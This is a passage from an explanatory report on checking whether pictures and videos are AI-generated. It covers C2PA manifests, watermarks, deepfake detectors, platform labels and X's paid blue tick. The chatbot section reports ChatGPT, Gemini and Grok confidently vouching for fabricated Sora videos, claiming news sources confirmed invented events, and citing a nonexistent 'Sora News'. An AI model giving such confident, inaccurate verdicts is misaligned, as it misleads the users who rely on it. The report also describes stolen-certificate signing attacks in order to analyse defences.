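The paper focuses on contradictory signals, where the manifest has a valid signature and describes only a person's edits, but the watermark identifies the picture as AI-generated. This can happen without anyone breaking the cryptography, because C2PA doesn't require signers to declare that AI was involved. It could even happen by accident, since the specification doesn't require an editing program to check for a watermark before signing.

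The validator correctly confirms that the manifest is intact, and the detector correctly finds the watermark, but the two results lead to opposite conclusions. A viewer who runs only one check has no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers showed this by submitting three versions of one generated, watermarked image to the public Content Credentials website. The site reported no credentials for the version without a manifest and identified the version with an honest manifest as AI-generated. It presented the third version, whose manifest left out the AI origin, as a picture that a person had edited. All three versions contained the watermark, but the site doesn't check for watermarks.

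The proposed remedy is to check the manifest and the watermark together and flag any picture that has an AI watermark but a valid manifest with no mention of AI. The researchers tested this on 3,500 images, made by putting the same 500 generated pictures through each of seven combinations of watermarking, signing and ordinary alteration. The check caught all 2,000 contradictory cases and raised no false alarms.

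That result shows that the logic works, but it is weak evidence of how often it would work in practice. All the images came from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and all the watermarks from one system, Meta's Pixel Seal, which the researchers chose for its robustness. They controlled both the marking and the detection, so they always had the right detector. A platform would need access to the detectors for every watermark in circulation. The certificates were also self-signed, and the website showed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised. The researchers expect that warning to disappear with a certificate from a recognised issuer. That seems right, but they did not test it.

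The test set also contained no real photographs. This matters because a picture with contradictory signals might not be an "authenticated fake", as the researchers call it. It could also be a photograph that somebody retouched with an AI tool, or a genuine photograph with a forged watermark. Jia and colleagues are more cautious and treat a disagreement between the content and its signed history as a reason to investigate. A reviewer can use the joint check to decide which pictures to investigate, but not to settle which signal is wrong.

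Its bigger weakness is the top right of the table, a valid manifest with no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues label this state "Authenticated Content", since a genuine photograph from a signing camera would normally belong there. A generated picture also belongs there if its manifest doesn't mention AI and its watermark was never added or didn't survive. The researchers did not test this state. Real photographs don't normally have AI watermarks, so a missing watermark looks ordinary, although the researchers argue that removing one leaves an observable absence. They later concede that a fake with an unreadable watermark is arguably more dangerous than one whose watermark contradicts its manifest, because even the joint check can't detect it.

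### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues at Microsoft did a broader theoretical analysis that also included fingerprints and allowed for errors and attacks. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates a picture in its own data centre, signs a manifest, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint, and keeps databases linking the watermark and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest. They listed the results a validator might later get. The manifest can be missing, present with a hash that matches the file, or present with a hash that doesn't. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results, including a failure to reach the database.

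They arrived at 60 combinations, of which 20 give high confidence that the file is exactly what the company signed and that its manifest is unchanged. In 16 of those 20, the attached manifest is valid and matches the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. The watermark can therefore undo a crude deception in which somebody replaces the original manifest with another, because it still points to the original.

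Both routes require an exact match between the file and the hash, which is hard to meet for anything that circulates online. If a platform recompresses the picture, the watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash will no longer match. The validator can't tell harmless recompression from a change to the scene, so the study rates the result as low confidence. Fingerprints never give high confidence on their own because they tolerate small changes, which can alter what a picture means.

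The study recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. This would spare viewers much misleading detail, but they would see no result for most pictures. Some will assume those pictures passed the check, as happens when a watermark is missing. Young and colleagues suggest that tools might eventually display a notice that they cannot establish a picture's provenance.

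The recommended order of checks causes a different problem. If the attached manifest is valid and matches the file, the study's procedure stops there, since there is "no need to check watermark or fingerprint". Assuming a certificate from a trusted issuer, this procedure would return a high-confidence result for the contradictory images that Nemecek and colleagues made, without reading the watermark. None of the 60 combinations covers this contradiction, in which a file has a valid attached manifest and a watermark that leads to a manifest for some other version of the picture.

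The study describes its list as illustrative, and the procedure is reasonable under its assumptions. A company that signs its own output in its own data centre knows whether AI made it. The procedure becomes unreliable when a platform applies it to manifests from anyone else, whose statements may be false.

### Signals that mislead together

Young and colleagues also work through three hypothetical "reversal" attacks, which make synthetic content appear authentic or authentic content appear synthetic. For each attack, they compare what a viewer would see with a good display and with a poor one.

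In one scenario, somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the viewer sees a notice that AI generated or modified it. The notice is accurate in a sense, but the viewer may dismiss the whole scene as fake. A tool that only reads the watermark can't provide much more detail. One that reads the manifest could show a small copy of the original and mark the area that changed, so the viewer can judge whether the edit matters.

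In another scenario, the viewer sees a real photograph of an old disaster with today's date, or a photograph of a current event with a date from years ago. Somebody has changed the ordinary, unsigned metadata, and the tool displays it as if it were reliable. Young and colleagues recommend that tools display only signed information, so the viewer would see no date in this case. That would help with the five-year-old picture of Mill Street, but not completely, because Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators also display replaced timestamps on signed files.

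The most serious scenario is a generated picture that passes for a photograph. Somebody uses a stolen certificate to sign a false record that a camera captured the picture, which has no AI label or detectable watermark. If the theft is known and the validator's trust list is up to date, the validator will withhold the result or warn of low security. Otherwise it will display the false record as valid, and Young and colleagues accept that even a tool limited to high-confidence results could do this.

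The joint check would classify this picture as authenticated content, since its signals don't conflict. In Microsoft's list, a valid manifest with no detectable watermark accounts for five of the 20 high-confidence combinations. The missing watermark adds almost no support to the manifest, because the picture would lack a watermark whether it came from a camera or from a generator that doesn't add one. A viewer who treats the two results as independent confirmation will be more confident than one who ran a single check.

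Preventing this depends on the certificates, because the content offers no clue. Young and colleagues want trust lists to change promptly after an incident and each certificate to reflect how secure the signing device is. C2PA's conformance program now assigns security levels, but when the study appeared there was no guidance on how to show them to viewers. Buchanan's fake Pixel photograph also showed that the levels are no guarantee.

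## How often do detectors and chatbots pass fakes as real?

If the flood picture reaches a viewer without a manifest or a readable watermark, the viewer can only examine the picture itself. A detector does this automatically, and many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Published error rates for both vary enormously. In recent tests, some tools caught every fake and others passed nearly all of them. Much of the difference depends on how closely the fakes resemble those in the tool's training data.

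### What a detector learns

Developers train a detector on a large collection of items labeled real or fake. The detector adjusts its internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups. Nobody specifies what a fake looks like, so the detector learns whatever differences the collection happens to contain.

Some of those differences come from the method used to make the fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes older image generators, the diffusion models that have largely replaced them, and tools that swap one face for another in a real picture. Each leaves different statistical traces, so a detector tuned to one may do badly on the others.

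Other differences between real and fake images are accidental. If most of the real photographs in a collection are compressed and most of the fakes aren't, a program can score well by recognising compression. It may then pass a fake as real if someone compresses it. Miyachi and Uys (2026) note in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that later analysis found shortcuts of this kind in GenImage, a benchmark with millions of pictures.

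The software labels media real or fake by comparing the detector's score with a threshold, often 0.5. For a video, many detectors score a sample of frames and average the results, so a brief manipulation may barely change the average.

Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake from the test set a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. On a scale of 0 to 100, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. A detector with an AUROC below 50 tends to rank fakes as more genuine than real items.

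A detector with a high AUROC can still pass most fakes. Miyachi and Uys tested a detector made by their employer, BitMind, on videos shared on social media in 2024. It achieved an AUROC of 82.2, higher than the best commercial result they cite for that collection. But when they set the threshold so that the detector flagged only 1% of real videos, it passed 76% of the fakes. At that setting, a real video is only 1.3 times as likely to pass as a fake, so a pass is very weak evidence that a video is real. A platform that wants to avoid accusing honest users might well choose such a setting.

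### New generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on videos from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The benchmark has 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. The researchers generated fakes to match each real clip, using a written description or the clip's first frame. They cut every clip to five seconds, removed the sound and excluded videos with captions, because a detector might have used the captions as a clue.

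Two of the detectors analyse how a video changes over time. They scored 94.3 and 92.3 AUROC on CelebDF++, an earlier benchmark of face swaps and animated faces, but 49.8 and 63.1 on DF26. The best of the nine detectors, which analyses individual frames, fell from 89.9 to 69.7.

The detector that averaged 49.8 scored 20.5 on clips from the commercial generator Grok Imagine 1.0. In about four out of five pairs of real and fake clips, it rated the real one as more likely to be fake. All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos with altered faces. A fully generated scene may contain none of the traces that such alterations leave.

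To test how much of the failure was due to old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single newer generator. When they used HunyuanVideo 1.5, the detector scored at least 93.1 on three commercial generators absent from its training data, including Google's Veo 3.1. But it scored only 69.9 on a fourth, Kling 3.0, slightly worse than before retraining. Using a second generator instead barely changed the average score, and using a third lowered it.

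So DF26 largely tests how detectors perform once they are out of date, and it included no commercial product. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who researches deepfake detection, told CJR, a journalism magazine, that detectors become outdated if their training data doesn't include the newer kinds of fakes. Companies can respond by retraining often. Miyachi and Uys found that successive versions of BitMind's video detector improved from 86.4 to 93.6 AUROC on generators missing from the oldest version's training data. But these are the company's own tests, and every detector is at a disadvantage against a new generator until its next update.

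### What people can spot

In the DF26 study, volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, also judged muted clips. Across 232 sessions, they correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the DF26 fakes. They caught more of the fakes from two earlier benchmarks, 74.5% and 69.8%.

The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", and its description of the 52.6% detection rate for fakes as near chance are too pessimistic. Participants called only 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they were about twice as likely to suspect a fake clip as a real one. They were also about 1.6 times as likely to accept a real clip as a fake one. They could therefore tell real from fake to some extent, but not reliably.

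When LTX 2.3 generated clips from a real first frame, they caught only 25.2% of the fakes. They flagged real clips as fake at almost the same rate, so they apparently could not tell them from the fakes.

People and detectors often failed on different videos. Three detectors scored around 80 AUROC on the LTX clips that participants couldn't distinguish from real ones. Participants caught 76.5% of the Grok Imagine clips, but most of the detectors scored below 50 on them. It may therefore be a mistake to overrule a detector because a clip looks fine, or to trust one over an obvious visual flaw.

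People did better with still portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,667 adults judged portraits one at a time, with 85% accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. The fakes came from two generators available in July 2025, and the participants were self-selected volunteers who, unlike someone scrolling past a flood picture, had been warned that some of the images were fake.

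### Compression, overlays and small edits

Posting a fake online can make it harder to detect, even if nobody has tried to disguise it, because platforms shrink and compress uploads, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors use. On one large benchmark, BitMind's image detector scored an AUROC of 93.6 on the original files, 85.5 after compression and 79.9 after shrinking.

People also add subtitles, logos, stickers and beauty filters. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFake-MIX, a benchmark that includes clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. All eight detectors tested did worse on the social-media clips than on the benchmarks where they had excelled. The paper's conclusion describes a fall in accuracy from 99% to 69%, but in the detailed results those figures are for one detector, LAA-Net.

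The researchers then added overlays to laboratory videos to measure their effect separately. A detector with 99.8% accuracy on the originals averaged 69.3% with overlays. In another test, retouching increased the share of fakes that a detector passed as real from 27.1% to as much as 39.3%. Some kinds of retouching also increased the share of real faces that the detector flagged as fake, from 21.7% to as much as 35.0%. Many honest users retouch their videos, so a platform can't treat retouching as a sign of deception.

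Small edits cause a different problem, because a score for the whole image averages a small synthetic area with a large real one and comes out as real. If somebody uses AI to add a stranded car to a real photograph of Mill Street, for example, nearly all of the picture is still authentic. Deshmukh and colleagues consider edits of this kind, made with a phone's built-in AI tools, the hardest category in their test.

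Reporters ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). Many tools caught a simple AI-generated picture of two people laughing but had more trouble with a detailed harbour scene. Most missed AI edits to real photographs. They also passed an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis that the White House had posted. Overall, the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones, so their typical error was to pass a fake as real.

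### What a commercial pass is worth

Deshmukh and colleagues tested five commercial products, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 free detectors on the same 100 images. They chose 79 fakes for their difficulty, including near-duplicate face swaps, stills from generated videos and AI photo edits, and added 21 real photographs. Seventy-eight of the images were small, measuring no more than 256 pixels on the longer side.

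The commercial products did best as a group, with a median AUROC of 90.0, compared with 63.2 for the general-purpose models and 56.6 for the free detectors. But the commercial products differed greatly in how many fakes they passed. The last column of the table applies the odds formula, which divides the share of real photographs that passed by the share of fakes that passed.

| Product | Fakes passed | Real photographs flagged | AUROC | Ratio for a pass |
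|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 1.3% | 14.3% | 97.9 | 67 |
| Reality Defender | 16.5% | 9.5% | 89.0 | 5.5 |
| TruthScan | 64.6% | 0% | 92.3 | 1.5 |
| Hive | 69.6% | 0% | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| Sightengine | 74.7% | 0% | 70.2 | 1.3 |

If a viewer thinks the flood picture is equally likely to be real or fake, a pass from Reality Defender should raise the probability that it is real to about 85%. If the picture comes from an account that posts fakes four times out of five, the same pass raises the probability from 20% to only 58%. A pass from Hive raises it to 59% in the first case and 26% in the second.

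TruthScan had a slightly higher AUROC than Reality Defender, meaning it separated real from fake slightly better, but it passed almost four times as many fakes. This is because the researchers converted every product's output to a common scale and applied a threshold of 0.5, which for TruthScan and Hive turned out to be a very cautious cutoff for calling something fake. A customer could lower the threshold to catch more fakes, but would get more false alarms.

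The ratios are imprecise because the test was so small. Neural Defend's ratio of 67 depends on a single missed fake, and three more misses would have cut it to about 17. A perfect record on 21 real photographs is also weak evidence, because a product that wrongly flags one real photograph in ten would still have about an 11% chance of making no errors on them.

In April and May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war through five detectors, including Hive and Sightengine. The detectors wrongly labeled the photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 results (13.33%). ScamAI produced six of those ten errors. NewsGuard warns that people can use such results to dismiss real evidence.

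### Microsoft's estimate and the detector paradox

Drawing on analyses by a Microsoft team, Young and colleagues "speculate" that accuracy could be much higher, around 95% or more, when the media comes from a known generator and nobody has manipulated it to fool the detector. They add that pictures with AI-filled areas are harder to detect. If a detector with 95% accuracy were wrong equally often on real and fake media, it would be 19 times as likely to pass a real item as a fake one. A pass would then move a viewer from even odds to 95% confidence that the item is real.

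This estimate is compatible with the poor results on DF26, which tested detectors on generators that were new to them, because the Microsoft estimate is for a detector whose developers know the generators. But a viewer usually doesn't know which generator made a picture, and a deceiver can choose an unfamiliar one. Young and colleagues also cite research in which deliberate attacks reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. The study publishes no test set or separate error rates for the 95% figure, so the figure is best read as an informed guess about favourable conditions.

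Even when a detector is accurate, greater trust in it makes the fakes it still misses more convincing, a paradox that Young and colleagues describe. They consider these misses potentially the most devastating.

A better detector makes each fake it misses more persuasive, but it still reduces the total amount of misplaced belief as long as people's trust matches its real performance. Suppose a detector passes 98% of genuine items and 30% of fakes. A viewer who starts from even odds should be 77% confident that an item that passes is genuine. If an improved version passes only 10% of fakes, the viewer should be 91% confident, but only a third as many fakes get through.

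The total number of fakes people accept can rise if trust grows too quickly. For example, if people are wary of the first detector and accept only a quarter of the fakes it passes, they accept 7.5 of every 100 fakes tested. If they then accept 95% of the fakes the improved version passes, they accept 9.5. Young and colleagues don't measure whether trust changes this way, so the paradox remains a plausible concern. It is most serious when one believed fake, such as a forged video of a president announcing a military strike, could do great damage even if the total falls.

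### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can try to verify a picture by examining it, searching the web for the event or, in some apps, running a watermark detector. The user sees a fluent answer but may not know which method the chatbot used.

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test from January 2026. NewsGuard's analysts made 20 videos with OpenAI's Sora, each promoting a false claim. They removed the visible Sora logo from copies of the videos and uploaded both versions to three chatbots. For each video, they asked once whether it was real and once whether AI had generated it, which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

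| Chatbot | Failed to identify the fake, logo removed | Failed to identify the fake, logo visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

When shown a fabricated clip of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it. In one test with the logo visible, Grok attributed the video to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist.

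The failure rates include answers in which a chatbot declined to give a verdict. Declining doesn't expose a fake, but it is much less harmful than vouching for one, so the figures somewhat overstate how often the chatbots misled users. However, the chatbots rarely admitted that they couldn't do the task. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. The test also included no real videos, so it didn't measure how often the chatbots correctly identify real videos as real. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much a chatbot's approval should count as evidence that a video is real.

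OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. Google replied that it had announced verification only for content from its own AI. Both companies have since expanded their watermark checks, but the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight reports that OpenAI's verification tool handles still images and sound, not video, so it would not have helped with these clips.

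### Full Fact's trial and the companies' objections

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims that were circulating. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question shortly before publishing each fact check, then asked again afterwards. In August, it reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

Fourteen of the 33 errors it lists from before publication involve a generated or edited picture or video that at least one model called real. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight. In another ten, a model assigned a picture or video to the wrong place, date or event. This second kind of error would matter for the five-year-old photograph of Mill Street, which no AI detector could expose because no AI was involved.

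Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a programming interface, which differs from the consumer version of ChatGPT. It also said that Full Fact gave the model links to social media posts without the underlying picture or video files, which affects how to interpret the results. Google said that the trial used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them.

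OpenAI's point about links is serious, because a model that receives only a link may never have processed the picture. In that case, the test shows little about the model's ability to spot a fake, though it does show that the model may vouch for a picture it hasn't processed. Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact checks of the claims were already online. Full Fact had found that models often corrected their answers once they could find its articles, as did all the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture. Older models don't account for all the errors, since some came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation.

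### Newer models

General-purpose models have improved quickly at judging at least one kind of picture, portraits. Kim and colleagues showed 19 models four labelled examples each, then gave them the same task as the people in their portrait experiment. The best of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 roughly matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

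It passed about 13% of the AI portraits as real and flagged fewer than 2% of the real photographs as AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 erred in the opposite direction, catching all 132 AI portraits but labelling 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. On this material, a pass from Claude Fable 5 would have been excellent evidence that a portrait was real, but an AI label would have been much less reliable.

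These tendencies may not carry over to another test. Kim and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled 68% of real photographs as AI-generated. In VendorBench-100, the same model flagged none of the 21 real photographs and passed about 65% of the fakes as real. The two studies used different pictures and instructions, and only Kim and colleagues gave examples. Even within their study, when they changed the examples and reran the test, the models changed their answers at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, though some of this variation was random.

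Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, tested six somewhat older models on faces from seven generators. Shown a real face and a fake one together, GPT-5.2 picked correctly 82.5% of the time on average, but someone checking a suspicious profile picture doesn't have a genuine one beside it for comparison. In the same study, Gemini was about 10% less accurate on images with Google's invisible SynthID watermark than on images without it. The researchers suggest that the watermarking may hide some visual flaws. A model's visual judgement of a picture can't replace running the watermark detector.

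Users may find a chatbot more convincing than a detector because it gives reasons. Kim and colleagues analysed 3,738 chatbot explanations and found that most of the common ones matched the model's verdict. When a model answered "AI", it tended to describe the skin as too smooth, whether or not the portrait was fake. Almost none of the explanations expressed uncertainty, while 49% of the human participants said they relied partly on intuition. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), which tests models on AI-generated visual misinformation, gives examples of models confidently accepting fakes. It attributes these errors to plausible layouts, tidy lettering, familiar interface designs and realistic camera flaws, all of which a good generator can reproduce.

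### Checking a claim and checking a file

Chatbots did much better in a July 2026 experiment on state propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots, all with web access, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than traditional search engines. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

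Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. NPR's standard was strict, since it failed any answer that mixed accurate and misleading statements. That makes the chatbots' performance more impressive.

But the questions were text, and the chatbots could answer them by checking what reliable sources had reported. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories. In its Sora test, NewsGuard asked about the origin of a particular video, which a web search can establish only if somebody has written about the video. A search can even mislead the chatbot if it turns up real news about similar events, as may have happened with the immigration arrest.

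A chatbot that relies on web searches is least dependable in the first hours after a fake appears. If somebody posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded street during a real storm, a search will find genuine reports of flooding nearby but no article about the picture. A few days later, after a local newspaper has published an article tracing the picture's origin, the same chatbot may well give the right answer.

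## What do platforms show users, and what do they leave out?

Most people who come across the flood picture will see it in a feed, with a notice beside it only if the platform has added one. They will never put it through a validator, a detector or a chatbot.

### From the upload to the label

Suppose the press photographer uses an AI tool to remove a power line from her picture of Mill Street. The tool signs a manifest that describes the edit and refers to the camera's original. It also discloses the use of AI in a tag in the file's ordinary, unsigned metadata. She then posts the picture on a social network.

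Platforms may miss the ordinary tag or the C2PA manifest. Commenting on labelling tests from March 2026, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, concluded that Instagram seemed to read the ordinary tag but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it recognised only OpenAI's simpler manifests and missed Google's. Whether a picture got a label therefore depended partly on whether the generator and the platform used the same format. IPTC wants generators to use both formats.

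A platform can also read a file's C2PA data without showing users the result. Andy Parsons, who directs content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read this data but sometimes use it only internally.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, tested how much of a file's original record survives an upload. The researchers posted AI-generated files, downloaded them again where the platform allowed it, and found that most of the original signals were gone. Signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read, including watermarks, generally survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a record of its own AI label to the file. Someone who saves a picture from TikTok may therefore get a record of that label without the manifest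 that led to it.

If a platform does show a label, it leaves out most of the manifest's contents. One of Instagram's labels reads "AI info" and one of TikTok's reads "Contains AI-generated media", but neither indicates how much of the picture AI changed. TikTok's mobile app sometimes adds "AI-modified" or "AI-generated" when a user taps the label, but the label on its website isn't clickable. Platforms usually omit the signer too, although some YouTube descriptions name a source, such as OpenAI. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest or explore it in another tool, so that people can find out where the edits are if they want to.

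The label also gives little idea of how sure the platform is, since it may rest on a signed manifest or only on the poster's word. TikTok and Instagram distinguish labels that creators apply from those the platform adds. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove that system's labels, but not labels that come from more reliable signals. A viewer would have to open the description to learn which kind of label a post has, if the information is there at all.

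Some labels are easy to miss. Instagram and YouTube put some AI notices only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Among the AI-labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, the label was directly visible on 60% of those from Instagram, 82% of those from YouTube, and all of those from TikTok and X.

### Test uploads

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files by asking ten popular AI tools for realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from empty accounts, posting only the videos on YouTube, and checked for an automatic label 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 posts, or 61%.

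The paper's abstract describes these uploads as "carrying standard AI provenance signals", but two of the 17 files had only a visible watermark and nothing for software to read. The other 15 files disclosed the use of AI in a standard way, and the platforms labelled 34 of their 52 posts, or 65%. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA data, yet each missed files whose manifests a public validator could verify. Nobody had tried to disguise these files, so they were among the easiest fakes for a platform to label.

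Indicator had already run similar tests twice. In October 2025, it published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). In March 2026, it repeated the test with more than 200 pictures and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
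| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not included | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not included |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not included |

The results of the two tests differ most on Instagram, and the choice of AI tools doesn't explain the difference. Five of the 17 files in September came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used, and Instagram labelled all five. Instagram probably changed its methods between the two tests. IPTC thought Instagram wasn't reading C2PA manifests in March. If so, it would have missed the disclosures in Google's and OpenAI's files. In September it labelled files from Grok whose only machine-readable disclosure was a C2PA manifest. It also labelled a picture with no machine-readable signal, so it may have been using a detector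 as well.

YouTube also introduced a new detection system between the tests, and European rules on marking AI output began to apply in August. But the methods differed too. Indicator found that the upload device affected whether a label appeared, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used one account per platform and standard settings. Their sample was so small that one file changes Instagram's rate by six percentage points. The overall rates are even harder to compare, because Indicator left out X, the worst performer in September, and Rijsbosch and colleagues left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, the best performers in March.

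### Deepfakes in the feed

Test uploads show what happens to files that arrive with their signals intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts at the end of August 2026 to find out what platforms label in practice. They searched for 15 keywords on sensitive subjects, such as "war", "storm" and "trump", and five about AI, such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand, including 400 from the sensitive keywords.

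They counted a post as a deepfake if it was generated or manipulated, realistically imitated a recording of something that exists or could exist, and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. They judged this from the position of someone with little digital experience who watches the post once at normal speed. The definition follows European Commission guidelines and doesn't require intent to deceive.

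The 400 posts on sensitive subjects included 43 deepfakes (11%), of which 14 had a platform label, giving the audit's headline figure of 33%. With so few deepfakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%, and the numbers for individual platforms are too small to rank them. Among all the deepfakes in the sample with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views. If the unlabelled ones resembled the rest, they were widely viewed too.

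Labels were much more common on posts found with the AI keywords. The researchers suggest that people who mention AI in a caption may also be more willing to declare it to the platform, or less likely to strip out the signals. Labels therefore tend to appear where the caption already discloses the use of AI, and are less common on posts showing war footage or politicians. Some posts had a visible mark in the picture, but it was often easy to overlook. Of the 31 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts with such a mark, 14 had only a small Gemini sign in the corner.

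The researchers' judgement is another source of uncertainty, because they required clear visual signs before they called anything generated and so probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no such signs had a platform AI label. The platform may have had evidence that the researchers couldn't see, or it may have labelled genuine posts by mistake. The researchers couldn't tell which, and they give no rate for wrongly labelled genuine posts. They also couldn't count deepfakes that the platforms had removed before the search.

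### What a missing label is worth

The 33% figure allows an estimate of how much a missing label should reassure a viewer. Suppose that 10% of posts are deepfakes. Nobody has measured the share across whole platforms, but 10% is close to the 11% in the sample on sensitive subjects. Suppose also that platforms label 33% of deepfakes and never label a genuine post.

Out of 1,000 posts, 100 are then deepfakes and 900 are genuine. The platforms label 33 of the deepfakes, which leaves 67 among the 967 unlabelled posts:

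chance that an unlabelled post is a deepfake = 67 ÷ (67 + 900) = 6.9%

The viewer should have put the chance at 10% before looking for a label. The missing label is weak evidence that the post is genuine, because a genuine post is only about 1.5 times as likely as a deepfake to be unlabelled. The next table keeps the 10% assumption and varies the share of deepfakes that get a label.

| Share of deepfakes labelled | Chance that an unlabelled post is a deepfake |
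|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 33% | 6.9% |
| 61% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The 20% row is roughly the lower end of the confidence interval. It also describes a viewer who doesn't open descriptions on a platform that labels 33% of deepfakes but makes only 60% of its labels directly visible, the proportion on Instagram. This viewer sees labels on about 20% of deepfakes, and the hidden labels don't help them tell real posts from fake ones.

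The assumption that platforms never label genuine posts is unrealistic, but it hardly affects the result. If platforms wrongly labelled 2% of genuine posts, the chance that an unlabelled post is a deepfake would rise only from 6.9% to 7.1%. The mistakes would matter more for labelled posts, because 18 of the 51 labels would be on genuine ones. A viewer who assumed that a labelled post was a deepfake would be wrong about a third of the time.

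For deliberate deception, 33% is probably too high. The audit's deepfakes include posts by people who had no reason to hide their use of AI, whereas a deceiver can avoid the signals. A missing label would then be weaker evidence of authenticity than the table suggests, though experiments have found that some people take it as a sign that media is real.

### What the blue tick certified

Platforms also display account badges meant to help viewers judge who is posting. If an account with the local newspaper's name posts the flood picture, whether people believe it may depend on a blue tick beside the name.

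On Twitter, the tick showed that the company had verified the account. Samyn and Rossetti (2026) explain in *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that the tick let users pick out the real actor or journalist from several accounts with the same name. When a picture appeared on a newspaper's verified account, the tick gave viewers some reason to think that the newspaper itself had posted it and had a reputation to lose if it was fake, though the tick never established that the picture was genuine.

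X, formerly Twitter, kept the blue tick's appearance but changed its meaning, and anyone can now get one by paying for a subscription. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of this to the tick and the rest to failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data.

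UKE, the Polish communications regulator, points out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users. The Act does prohibit deceptive design, and X violated this ban by continuing to present accounts as "verified" after it had stopped properly confirming who ran them.

*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) summarizes the Commission's main findings. Twitter had confirmed users' identities before granting the tick. X gave it to anonymous subscribers and dealt with at least some impersonators only afterwards. Its human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, which the Commission considered too little to verify anyone's identity meaningfully. EU Law Radar exaggerates slightly when it says the tick "verifies nothing", since X did review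 applications, but that review was not an adequate replacement for Twitter's identity checks.
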